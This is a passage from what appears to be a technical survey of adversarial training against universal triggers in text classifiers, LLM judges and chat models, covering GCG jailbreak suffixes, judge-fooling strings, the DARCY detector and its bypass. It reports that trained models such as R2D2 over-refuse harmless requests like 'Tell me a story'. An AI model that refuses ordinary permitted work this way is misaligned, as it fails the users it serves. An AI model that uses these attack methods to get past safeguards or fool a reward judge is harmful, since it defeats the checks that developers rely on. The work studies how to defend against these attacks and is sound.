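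Attaching words also makes it harder to know the correct label. Changing pixel values by 8 out of 255 doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the trainer can safely keep the original label. This isn't always safe, even with images, because some of the strongest patterns that Mummadi and colleagues show hide the cat completely. With text, three words can change the meaning. A trainer who puts "sucks lifeless lifeless" in front of a favourable review and labels the result positive teaches the classifier to ignore real criticism. To avoid this, the trainer can ban words that could affect the correct label or ask people to label the new texts.

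A trigger leaves the original text intact, so a classifier could in principle answer correctly on every attacked text by ignoring the added words. A universal image pattern, by contrast, alters pixels throughout the picture. The closest equivalent in images is an adversarial patch, which covers part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Pérolat and colleagues also trained networks against round patches, placed at random positions, with diameters of 40% or 50% of the image size, and accuracy under attack improved on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A text classifier, however, may learn to ignore only the exact words it trained on.

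### The training loop

For a text classifier, the whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary data.
2. Search for triggers that work on the current model, using a sample of training examples and a separate search for each kind of error.
3. Attach the triggers to some or all of the training examples, keeping the true labels.
4. Train the classifier further on these examples, with or without the originals.
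5. Search for new triggers on the retrained classifier, and return to step 3.

In step 3, attaching the same trigger to reviews with either label ensures that the trigger carries no information about the answer. If the trainer attached it only to positive reviews, because it was made to get those classified as negative, every training text with the trigger would be positive. The classifier could then learn to treat the trigger as a sign of praise, which would amount to a planted trigger with the opposite effect.

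Arockiaraj and colleagues ran this loop on film reviews and attached randomly chosen triggers to between 40% and 100% of the training examples. They also varied how long the classifier trained in each round and whether its training data still included the original reviews. Their longest run had 100 rounds, each with up to five passes through the data, and took about two hours, or little more than a minute per round. It raised accuracy under attack considerably, but accuracy stayed below 50%. The loop runs quickly because the dataset has only 8,544 training sentences and the triggers have three words. For a large chat model, a single trigger search can take hours.

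### Why the search has to be repeated

A trainer who skips step 5 knows only how the classifier handles the triggers it has already seen. If P is the pool of stored triggers and S is the set of all permitted ones, then for any model:

max_{t∈P} E[L] ≤ max_{t∈S} E[L]

The loss on the stored triggers is a lower bound on the worst loss any universal trigger can cause. Training can push this bound close to zero while the true worst case stays high. This happened when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained on stored patterns. Text classifiers are probably vulnerable to the same problem, since they also seem to have many effective triggers.

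The trainer searches again to find where the retrained classifier is now weak. The old triggers stay in the pool because a classifier trained only on the newest one may lose its resistance to earlier ones, and the trainer could end up fixing the same weaknesses repeatedly. Fictitious play addresses this by training on every pattern found so far.

Even a new search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it may miss the most damaging trigger. For images, there is some evidence that a good search comes close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images 100,000 times from random starting points, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The evidence is weaker for text triggers, since different search methods reach clearly different losses with the same amount of computation.

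A weak search can make a defence look much better than it is. Shafahi and colleagues tested a network trained on tailored attacks that take a single gradient step. It correctly labelled 95.2% of images under that attack and 91.4% of unaltered images, but its accuracy fell to zero under a 20-step attack.

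## Text classifiers trained on their own triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly attacked and retrained a classifier on the SST film reviews, trying to protect it against triggers that make negative reviews look positive. Before retraining, the classifier labelled 3.0% of the attacked reviews correctly. After 100 rounds of new triggers and retraining, the best version labelled 48.8% correctly.

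| Reviews used for retraining | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting classifier) | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Originals, plus 60% of them with triggers | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Originals, plus all of them with triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Retraining raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by about 46 percentage points, from 3.0%, but the attack still worked on about half the reviews. The abstract understates the gain by giving it as 12% to 48%. The 12% comes from a different experiment, which restricted the trigger to natural phrases and used a classifier that got 89% of unaltered negative reviews right.

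Training only on reviews with triggers gave the best result on both measures, which surprised Arockiaraj and colleagues. They suggest that the triggers made the training data more varied. That doesn't explain why adding the original reviews made the results worse, since a mix of both kinds is even more varied. They report results from a single set of random seeds, and those results fluctuated a lot from round to round, so some of the difference may be luck.

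Accuracy under attack improved slowly, reaching 11% to 23% after 20 rounds across seven settings. The setting that reached 23%, with triggers on 60% of the reviews, took another 80 rounds to reach 32.9%. Accuracy was still trending upward when Arockiaraj and colleagues stopped, so a longer run might have done better. Their 20-round results don't clearly support their claim that putting triggers on more of the reviews helped. With up to five passes per round, accuracy under attack was 21% with triggers on 40% of the reviews, 23% with triggers on 60%, 16% with triggers on 80%, and 17% with triggers on all of them.

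### What the figures leave out

Arockiaraj and colleagues measure accuracy only on reviews with the label that the attacker wants to change, which here means negative reviews in both columns of the table. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 428 reviews. Under attack, the best classifier got 209 right, up from 13. On unaltered reviews it got 359 right, up from 353, so the apparent improvement there is six reviews.

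A classifier that labelled every text negative would score 100% in both columns, so retraining could raise both figures just by making the classifier lean towards "negative". Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if its score is above zero, and a trigger adds 4 points. Three negative reviews score −5, −3 and −1. With the trigger they score −1, 1 and 3, so the classifier gets only the first one right. If retraining only subtracted 2 from every score, the classifier would get two right under attack. It would also mislabel a mildly positive review that used to score 1, but a test on negative reviews alone can't detect that.

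Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on positive reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 48.8% comes from a shift towards predicting "negative". Such a shift is less likely in the two runs that kept the original reviews. It should have raised their accuracy on unaltered negative reviews, but that accuracy fell by about 4 points. The 32.9% from those runs may be the safer estimate of what the method achieves.

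Arockiaraj and colleagues don't say whether they ran a new trigger search against the finished classifier before measuring the 48.8%. If they reused triggers from earlier rounds, that figure may be too high.

The paper doesn't name the type of classifier. It says the attacked reviews were made with the 2019 search, but its introduction says the retraining used triggers from the newer method, which favours natural phrases. All the scores come from the development set, which the researchers had also used to compare settings, rather than from the 2,210 separate test reviews. They used one small dataset and didn't test other tasks or triggers that make positive reviews look negative.

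Arockiaraj and colleagues looked for a pattern in the reviews that still fooled the retrained classifier and found none. They print three examples, including "the lower your expectations, the more you'll enjoy it". A reader who saw that sentence after three words of praise might well take it as a recommendation, so in some of the remaining failures the trigger may have changed the review's correct label.

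### Learning to ignore praise

The searches in this direction found triggers full of praise, such as "wondrously radiant vitality". Training on these may teach the classifier to ignore real praise, just as training on "sucks lifeless lifeless" may teach it to ignore real criticism. Any damage would show up mainly on positive reviews, which the test left out.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured a similar side effect on a sentence-pair task like SNLI. They trained Google's language model BERT to keep its answer when words are replaced with synonyms. They then tested it with two attacks, one that swapped in synonyms, which should not change the answer, and one that replaced a single word with its opposite, which usually should. With this training, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 36% to 11%, but the error rate on the opposite-word attack, where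 BERT wrongly kept its old answer, rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, that error rate rose from 56% to 67%.

BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the problem. Chen and colleagues reduced it by training the model to represent the synonym version of a text much like the original, and the opposite-word version differently. This cut the opposite-word failures to about 35%, though the synonym attack's success rate went back up to about 26%.

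These attacks change words inside each text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about universal triggers. The remedy it suggests is to include some training reviews whose added words really change the overall opinion, and to label them with the new opinion.

### Was the data at fault?

Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the original weakness came from the dataset and not from the model. They base this on a method that Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed for cases in which a model does well on a standard test and badly on a harder "challenge" set. The method trains the model a little further on a small sample from the challenge set, then measures its accuracy on both tests again. There are three main outcomes:

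1. The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model could learn from them once it had some.
2. Neither score changes. The model itself probably can't handle this kind of input.
3. The score on the original test falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for example because one label is much more common in one of them.

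Liu and colleagues applied this to six challenge sets and found all three outcomes. Two of the sets resemble handwritten universal triggers because their makers added one fixed phrase to every hypothesis. In one, the phrase was "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing the meaning. Training on only 100 examples from either set closed more than 90% of the gap between a model's two scores, and the model stayed accurate on the original test. Misspelled words remained about as hard after the extra training as before.

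By this standard, the film-review result is ambiguous. The best run closed a little over half of the gap between accuracy on unaltered and attacked reviews, reducing it from 79 points to 35. The runs that kept the original reviews closed about 42% of the gap and lost accuracy on unaltered reviews, which looks more like the third outcome. These results took 100 rounds of training, whereas a model learned to deal with a fixed phrase from 100 examples.

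The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, since Liu and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of phrase it had just trained on, while a repeated search looks for any phrase that still works. This difference makes it harder to draw the inference about data. If a classifier learns to ignore one phrase and then fails on the next, its training data may have lacked examples of both, or it may be unable to learn the general rule that a few words at the front shouldn't outweigh the rest of the text. Retraining one type of classifier on one dataset can't show which explanation is correct.

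A model may also pass the new test by learning something trivial. One of the six sets adds a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. After training on 400 examples, a reading-comprehension model closed more than 60% of its gap, but its score on the original test fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues think it had probably learned to exploit the fact that the misleading sentence always came last. Arockiaraj and colleagues always put the trigger at the front, so their classifier could have learned to discount the opening words. Attaching triggers to the end of the reviews would have tested this.

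Liu and colleagues also warn that their method is uninformative when most of the challenge examples have the same label, because a model can then succeed by learning to predict that label. The retrained classifiers' scores have a related weakness, because every review in the test was negative.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on sentence pairs that required it to compare numbers, such as "more than 7 years" and "less than 5 years". It seemed to learn the skill after about 10,000 examples, which by Liu and colleagues' reasoning would mean that the original data was at fault. But when they then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. BERT had apparently memorised particular pairs of numbers instead of learning to compare them, so the weakness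 was at least partly in the model.

The equivalent check for triggers would be to train on one kind and test on another, such as longer triggers or ones without sentiment words. Arockiaraj and colleagues report no such test. Their experiment shows that retraining helps, but it is weak evidence about what caused the vulnerability. For SNLI, there is much better evidence that the data is part of the cause, because Wallace and colleagues found strong triggers just by counting which words appear with which labels.

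### Other classifiers retrained on universal attacks

A few other studies have retrained models on strings that fool them across many inputs, usually with better results. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested models that read a passage and pick one of four answers. They took 8,372 answers written for other questions and looked for ones that the models usually ranked above the correct answer. Some of the strongest combined other options, such as "A, B and C". Replacing one of the wrong answers with "A, B and C" reduced a RoBERTa model's accuracy from 73.8% to 16.6%. Human readers did about as well with such irrelevant answers as without them.

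Lin and colleagues then retrained the model with a fifth option added to every question, drawn at random from the 400 most attractive irrelevant answers. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 72.5%, and accuracy on unaltered questions fell only slightly, to 72.3%. The retrained models were also less likely to choose from 600 other irrelevant answers that they hadn't trained on.

This is a much stronger recovery than on film reviews, but the task is easier in two ways. An answer written for a different passage is almost never correct, so training the model to reject such answers doesn't teach it to ignore real evidence. The attacker also had to choose from a fixed collection of existing answers. Lin and colleagues used the original models to select the 1,000 answers in this test, so the result doesn't show what a new search against the retrained models would find.

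More recent work concerns language models that act as judges, deciding whether a response to a question is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Developers use these decisions to reward other models during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges approve responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or the stock opening of a solution. They retrained two models on 160,000 ordinary judgements plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from real solutions and labelled as wrong. None of the ten empty responses they tested appeared among those sentences.

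The retrained judges almost never approved the ten responses, but most of that resistance may have come from the 160,000 ordinary judgements in their training data. An earlier judge, built from the same base model and trained only on those judgements, rejected nearly all of the responses on one dataset. On a harder dataset, the earlier judge approved one stock opening 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the smaller of the retrained judges.

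Zhao and colleagues also ran a check that the film-review experiment lacked. They worried that adding so many negative examples would bias the judges towards "no", so they compared the judges' decisions with people's on 500 ordinary responses. The smaller judge scored 0.90 on a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so it had evidently not become resistant by rejecting everything.

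In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) replaced the ten handpicked responses with an automatic search. The search collects short strings to which a model assigns high probability at that point in the text and keeps those that turn a "no" into a "yes". They retrained each judge on strings found using models from its own family, then tested it on those strings and on others found using different families. The table shows the share of wrong responses that a judge approved with at least one string in the set. In these tests the string replaced the whole response, which is easier for the attacker than adding it to a wrong solution.

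| Judge | Strings used for retraining | Strings from its own family | Strings from other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | As the search found them | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Nine types in equal amounts | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | As the search found them | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Nine types in equal amounts | 3.8% | 0.6% |

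Omni-Judge learned to reject every string it had trained on but became no better at rejecting unfamiliar ones. One type made up 44% of its training strings, and Li and colleagues think it was trained on too few of the other types. When they sorted the same strings into nine types and trained on each equally, Omni-Judge resisted unfamiliar strings much better. Adding strings without keeping this balance could make it less resistant. Training on 10 strings that covered all nine types cut the success rate of unfamiliar strings to 4%, but the rate rose to 99.9% with 50 strings, where most of the added strings came from two types. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

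Li and colleagues then searched again on the retrained judges. None of the 807 candidate strings from the new search on Qwen3-30B worked. The search on Omni-Judge also failed, but this is weaker evidence, because even before retraining the search had found no string that worked on more than one question. A better test for Omni-Judge used 3,954 new strings found on two other models. With these, the attack succeeded on 12% of wrong responses after balanced training and 31% after ordinary retraining.

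Outside this line of work, *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) reports that adversarial training made an automatic grader for medical education accept fewer bad answers, including some written with cheating strategies it hadn't trained on.

### Detecting triggers instead

A developer can also leave the classifier's answers unchanged and add a second program that rejects suspicious inputs. This seems easier than retraining, since the detector only has to detect an added trigger. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) takes this approach to protect essay-scoring programs. Detectors that check for odd wording will have trouble with triggers like those of Song and colleagues, which read more like ordinary English, so other detectors check for signs of a trigger inside the classifier.

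Le, Park and Lee (2020) compared two such detectors in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*. The simpler one, which they call self-attack, uses the same kind of data as adversarial training. The developer runs the 2019 search on the classifier several times, then trains a detector to recognise texts that contain the resulting triggers.

DARCY, their own method, plants decoys for the attacker to find:

1. For each label, the developer chooses several decoy words that the classifier can easily learn to associate with that label. Decoys for different labels must not be too similar, or they would confuse the classifier.
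2. The developer adds the decoys to some training texts with other labels and changes the labels to match. In one example, the decoy "queen gambit" goes on negative reviews, which the developer then labels positive. Training on these texts along with the ordinary ones turns the decoys into planted triggers.
3. The developer trains a detector to tell texts with decoys from ordinary texts, using the output of the classifier's last layer. Looking for the exact words wouldn't be enough, because an attacker's search may settle on similar ones.

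The decoys work so well as triggers that an attacker's search tends to end up at or near them, and the detector is trained to recognize them. Against the standard attack by an unsuspecting attacker, self-attack did about as well as DARCY on three of four datasets. The exception was SST. Le and colleagues think SST has many more misleading word patterns than the other datasets, so a few searches don't find them all. That would also help explain why 100 rounds of retraining on SST left so many weaknesses.

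A slightly more careful attacker can skip the strongest candidate words. Le and colleagues tested this by making the search ignore the 20 best words at each step. The table shows the results on SST for BERT and for a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. False alarms are ordinary texts that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Recurrent network: attacks caught | Recurrent network: false alarms | BERT: attacks caught | BERT: false alarms |
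|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attack | 35.9% | 3.7% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| DARCY, one decoy per label | 39.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| DARCY, five decoys per label | 89.4% | 3.2% | 89.4% | 1.6% |

With one decoy per label, the attacker can avoid it, and DARCY caught almost nothing on BERT. Five decoys are much harder to avoid. The 35.9% is self-attack's worst result in these tests. On another set of film reviews, self-attack caught 95% of the attacks on BERT, more than the 85% that DARCY caught with five decoys.

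The 89.4% of attacks caught and the 48.8% of attacked reviews answered correctly measure different things. A detector only has to reject an attacked text, while a retrained classifier has to label it correctly. A false alarm also leaves an ordinary user without an answer. The classifier behind DARCY is no more robust than before, and it contains extra triggers that the developer planted on purpose, so an attack that gets past the detector has a good chance of working.

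DARCY's protection therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Le and colleagues let an attacker who knew about the decoys build an imitation of the detector and search for triggers that it would miss. With one decoy per label, the real detector caught almost none of these attacks, but with ten or more it caught over 98%. An attacker who could see the real detector could search for triggers that fooled both it and the classifier, and detection then fell sharply however many decoys the developer had planted. In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later defeated DARCY with triggers that make the detector treat attacked text as ordinary. The attack also lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers.

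## Adversarial training of chat models against optimised suffixes

A trainer who adds a trigger to a film review can usually keep the review's original label. A harmful request to a chat model has no single correct response, because the model can refuse in many ways, so a developer who trains it against GCG suffixes has to choose what it should write. The main methods, most of which date from 2024, make this choice in much the same way but differ in where they apply the attack.

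### Three losses in place of a label

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out the version that later work builds on. Each training example combines a harmful request with the opening of a harmful reply, h, and a fixed refusal, r. Write x̂ for the request after the attack and p for the probability that the model gives to a reply. Training lowers the sum of three losses:

- away loss: −log(1 − p(h | x̂))
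- toward loss: −log p(r | x̂)
- retain loss: −log p(y | u)

In the retain loss, u is an ordinary message and y is a good reply to it. The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, so it directly opposes the GCG search. The toward loss makes the refusal more likely. A model trained with only the away and toward losses could do well by refusing everything, which the retain loss penalises.

Suppose a suffix raises the probability of the harmful opening to 90%. The away loss is then −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Once training has brought the probability down to 1%, the loss is about 0.01 and can barely fall further. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, got a worse balance between safety and usefulness with this formula, so they used log p(h | x̂) instead. This version has no lower bound, and going from 1% to 0.01% lowers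 it by another 4.6. In early experiments it tended to dominate training until the model stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore changed the away loss so that lowering it past a set value had almost no effect on training.

The retain loss also comes in two forms. The formula above trains the model to imitate the replies in a dataset, which may be worse than the replies it already gives. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also tried penalising any difference between the new model's probabilities and the original model's on ordinary messages. They found that this generally preserved the model's abilities better.

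### R2D2: a pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues trained on real GCG suffixes. A full search took 20 minutes for one request on a model with 7 billion weights, using one A100 GPU, which is far too slow to repeat throughout training. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), spreads the search over the whole training run:

1. Set up a pool of 180 attacked requests, each with its own suffix and its own harmful opening.
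2. Draw eight of them at random and run five GCG steps on each, against the current model.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on these eight and the retain loss on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.
4. Go back to step 2. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

R2D2 resembles the universal adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, who kept one image pattern and improved it after every batch. But they added that pattern to every image, whereas R2D2 ties each suffix to a single request and reuses it only for that request on later versions of the model. R2D2 therefore trains against tailored attacks, which is the harder objective, and is not universal adversarial training in the strict sense.

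The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. A full search for eight requests at every update would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. The reduced search makes the attacker weaker. The run contains 20,000 GCG steps in all, about 111 for each place in the pool, while Zou and colleagues used 500 steps for one suffix.

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral-7B and compared it with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that other developers built from the same base. Tailored GCG suffixes succeeded on 69.5% of 400 harmful requests with Zephyr and 5.5% with R2D2. The table gives separate results for two groups of these requests, 200 short ones and 100 with a passage of background text, and adds Meta's Llama 2 for comparison. The remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text.

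| Requests | Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Short | A suffix for each request | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Short | One suffix for many requests | 82.7% | 0.5% | 20.0% |
| With background | None | 86.0% | 48.0% | 3.0% |
| With background | A suffix for each request | 90.0% | 21.0% | 58.0% |
| With background | One suffix for many requests | 78.5% | 18.3% | 43.0% |

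Zephyr is a poor baseline because its developers didn't train it to avoid harmful replies, and it complied with 83% of the short requests even without an attack. Most of the drop from 90.5% to zero therefore comes from learning to refuse requests that have no suffix. Llama 2 is a better comparison for judging resistance to suffixes. Meta had trained it over several rounds against attacks written by people, and it refused every short request when not attacked. Tailored suffixes still made it comply with about a third of them, but never made the R2D2 model comply with any.

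Oddly, adding a suffix made the R2D2 model less likely to comply with requests that had background text. It complied with 48% of these without a suffix and 21% with one. This may be because the model partly learned to treat a garbled ending as a reason to refuse, which would protect it well against GCG but do little against harmful requests in plain English.

Although R2D2 never trained on shared suffixes, it also protected against them, as the inequality between the two objectives would suggest. The inequality doesn't guarantee this protection, because five GCG steps at a time may miss the worst suffix for a request.

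### Continuous adversarial training: the embeddings

Most of R2D2's computation goes into testing token swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided this by attacking the embeddings directly, where the attack can simply follow the gradient. For each harmful request, continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the following:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the request.
2. Take ten small steps that make the harmful reply more likely, keeping the change to each embedding within a fixed limit.
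3. Compute the away and toward losses on the altered request and the retain loss on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.

The training batches contain seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. Each request gets its own perturbation, with a separate change for every token, so the model is again trained against tailored attacks.

Users cannot type an embedding-space attack, because most altered embeddings match no real token. The inequality between the two objectives does not guarantee protection against GCG suffixes, because GCG adds any 20 tokens to the end of the prompt rather than slightly shifting the embeddings of existing tokens. Only experiments can show whether the protection carries over.

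It largely did. The table shows how often GCG succeeded on 40 harmful requests.

| Model | Before CAT | After CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 5% |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from extra safety training alone. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 to prefer refusals without any attack, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resist embedding attacks and how well they resist GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

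They also tested a variant called CAPO, which rewards the model for favouring the refusal over the harmful reply more strongly than the original model did. Because this comparison keeps the model close to the original, CAPO needs no ordinary conversations for training. On Phi-3-Mini it reduced GCG's success rate to zero, and the model answered 90% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 65% after CAT. On Gemma, GCG still succeeded 17.5% of the time, so neither variant is better in every case.

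### How much computation this saves

Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the network and reported that their methods needed 299 times fewer than R2D2. That figure matches CAPO, which used about 553,000 passes against R2D2's 166 million. CAT used 234,000, about 708 times fewer. Both comparisons assume that R2D2 trained for 2,000 updates. With the 500 that Mazeika and colleagues report, the ratios fall to about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT.

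The gap is narrower still in GPU time. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, lists 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s for CAT on Zephyr, or about 13 GPU-hours. This is roughly a tenth of R2D2's 128. Counting passes probably overstates the compute GCG needs, because GCG tests its candidates in large batches, which GPUs handle efficiently. A tenfold difference in GPU time is still enough to determine whether a small research group can run the experiment.

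### Latent adversarial training: the hidden activations

An attack can also change a model's hidden activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) split the model into two parts, where f turns text into activations at some hidden layer and g turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to the input, giving g(f(x + δ)), while latent adversarial training adds it to the activations, giving g(f(x) + δ).

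Casper and colleagues train a model against small changes to its hidden states, though they don't expect anyone to attack it this way. They argue that a search through the vast space of possible inputs will miss many failures, while the hidden layers represent concepts more compactly. A small change to a hidden state may therefore cause a failure that no one has found a prompt for. Some hidden states don't correspond to any possible input, however, so part of the training may address failures that can't occur.

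In their version, the attack aims only to make the correct output less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues instead optimised it to make the harmful reply more likely. On Llama 2, they altered the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, limiting the size of the change at each layer separately. They changed only the activations for the user's request, and combined this with an attack on the embeddings. Both teams compute a new perturbation for every example, so latent training also uses attacks tailored to individual examples.

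On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time before adversarial training and 0.9% after it. Refusal training with the same away and toward losses but no attack lowered the rate to 3.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues, however, found that refusal training alone achieved almost nothing on Gemma and Phi-3. The two teams used different models and losses, and either could explain the difference.

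When Sheshadri and colleagues removed the target and only pushed the model away from refusing, the trained model was much less resistant to GCG, but about as resistant to some other attacks.

Training Llama-2-7B with R2D2 cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 0.7%, and training it on embedding attacks cut the rate to 1.9%. Training on latent-space attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, and used more than 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

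These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from other papers, because the teams used different programs to judge whether a reply was harmful. For the same attack on Llama 3 without adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues got 19.7% with one judge and 59.6% with another.

### MixAT: rewording plus embeddings

CAT starts from the plain wording of a request, so its perturbations stay close to that wording. In about half of its training batches, MixAT first uses a language model to rewrite each harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request, as in CAT. The other batches use the plain request. Each rewording and perturbation is again specific to one request.

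A second version replaces some of the rewritten requests with GCG suffixes, which make up 10% of the training mix. Although the GCG searches run for only 100 steps, training on one H200 GPU took 16 hours instead of about two.

The team compared these methods on Zephyr-7B. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The team trained its own versions of the CAT and latent models with the original researchers' code.

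| Training | GCG success | XSTest requests answered | MMLU | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 98.8% | 56.2% | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 33.6% | 56.1% | $192 |
| CAT | 12.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% | $20 |
| Latent | 45.0% | 93.2% | 55.4% | $8 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 74.0% | 55.8% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% | $80 |

No method defended against GCG better than training on GCG. MixAT trained without suffixes did no better than CAT against GCG, and MixAT's developers acknowledge this as its main weakness. They designed it to resist a wider range of attacks, and it did much better against those.

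The latent result probably understates how well the method works. The team found it hard to tune on Zephyr, and another setting cut GCG's success rate to 20% but severely lowered the model's MMLU score. On Llama-3-8B, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released resisted every GCG attack and answered 63.6% of XSTest prompts. When the MixAT team tried to reproduce that model from the published code, GCG succeeded 17.5% of the time.

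MixAT also worked less well on Llama 3. GCG still succeeded on 22.5% of requests, down from 47.5%, while the share of XSTest requests the model answered fell from 98% to 40%. When GCG suffixes were added to the training, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests and the model answered 47.6% of XSTest requests. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT without GCG suffixes cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 5%, and the model answered 40.4% of XSTest requests.

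### The cost in refusals

On MMLU, the adversarially trained R2D2 model scored within a tenth of a point of Zephyr without that training, but it refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in XSTest. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to researchers usually running MMLU without the chat template, the fixed markers that indicate a conversation with a user. Safety training uses those markers, so without them the model behaves almost as if it had not been through that training.

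With the chat template on, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while ordinary Zephyr refused none. After CAT, Zephyr refused 217 and Gemma only five.

The R2D2 model's refusals depended heavily on phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user politely asked if it could tell one. Xhonneux and colleagues trace this to the training data, where nearly all harmful requests are commands, so the model seems to have learned to refuse commands. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones, and the R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them. All their CAT models except Phi-3-Mini answered at least 95%.

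Adversarial training also made models worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended replies out of 10, CAT lowered Zephyr's score from 7.28 to 5.51, and the R2D2 model scored 5.74. Mazeika and colleagues had reported a smaller loss for R2D2, 6.0 against 6.5, but they compared it with Mistral's own chat model. Latent training on Llama 3 had a smaller effect, lowering the MT-Bench score by about 1% and MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The same released model answered only 63.6% of XSTest, so the two tests could lead a developer to opposite conclusions about over-refusal.

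These figures also depend heavily on chance. The MixAT team trained Zephyr three times, changing only the random seed. GCG's success rate stayed between 7.5% and 12.5%, but the share of XSTest requests answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. The gap between MixAT and CAT in the table is about as wide as the XSTest range.

A developer can adjust the balance between robustness and ability after training. MixAT keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, which the developer can multiply by a constant before use. A constant of 0 gives the original model, and 1 gives the fully trained version. In the MixAT experiments on Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of ability, while values above 1 led to heavy over-refusal.

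An attacker can also send the same request more than once. Mazeika and colleagues tested each attack on a single reply, generated by always picking the most likely next token. The MixAT team drew ten replies to each attacked request from their Llama 3 model. Sampling with more randomness hardly changed the average success rate, but it made it more likely that at least one of the ten replies was harmful. A low attack success rate in the tables may therefore understate the risk for a chatbot that lets users regenerate answers.

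### Successors in 2026

The methods from 2024 are now baselines for newer ones. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues presented distributional adversarial training, which keeps CAT's attack on the embeddings but replaces its fixed list of requests with their diffusion-generated prompts. The method uses 16 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and perturbs the embeddings of each prompt separately.

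They also changed CAT itself. They dropped the cut-offs on the losses, replaced the retain loss with the penalty for departing from the original model, and removed the limit on perturbation size, leaving the number of steps as the only constraint on the attack. They made the same changes to the CAT models used for comparison, so any difference between the two methods should come from the new requests.

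Hu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Let R be the model's average loss under attack on natural requests, R′ the same average on requests from the diffusion model, M the largest possible loss, and ε a measure of how far the two kinds of request differ. Then:

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

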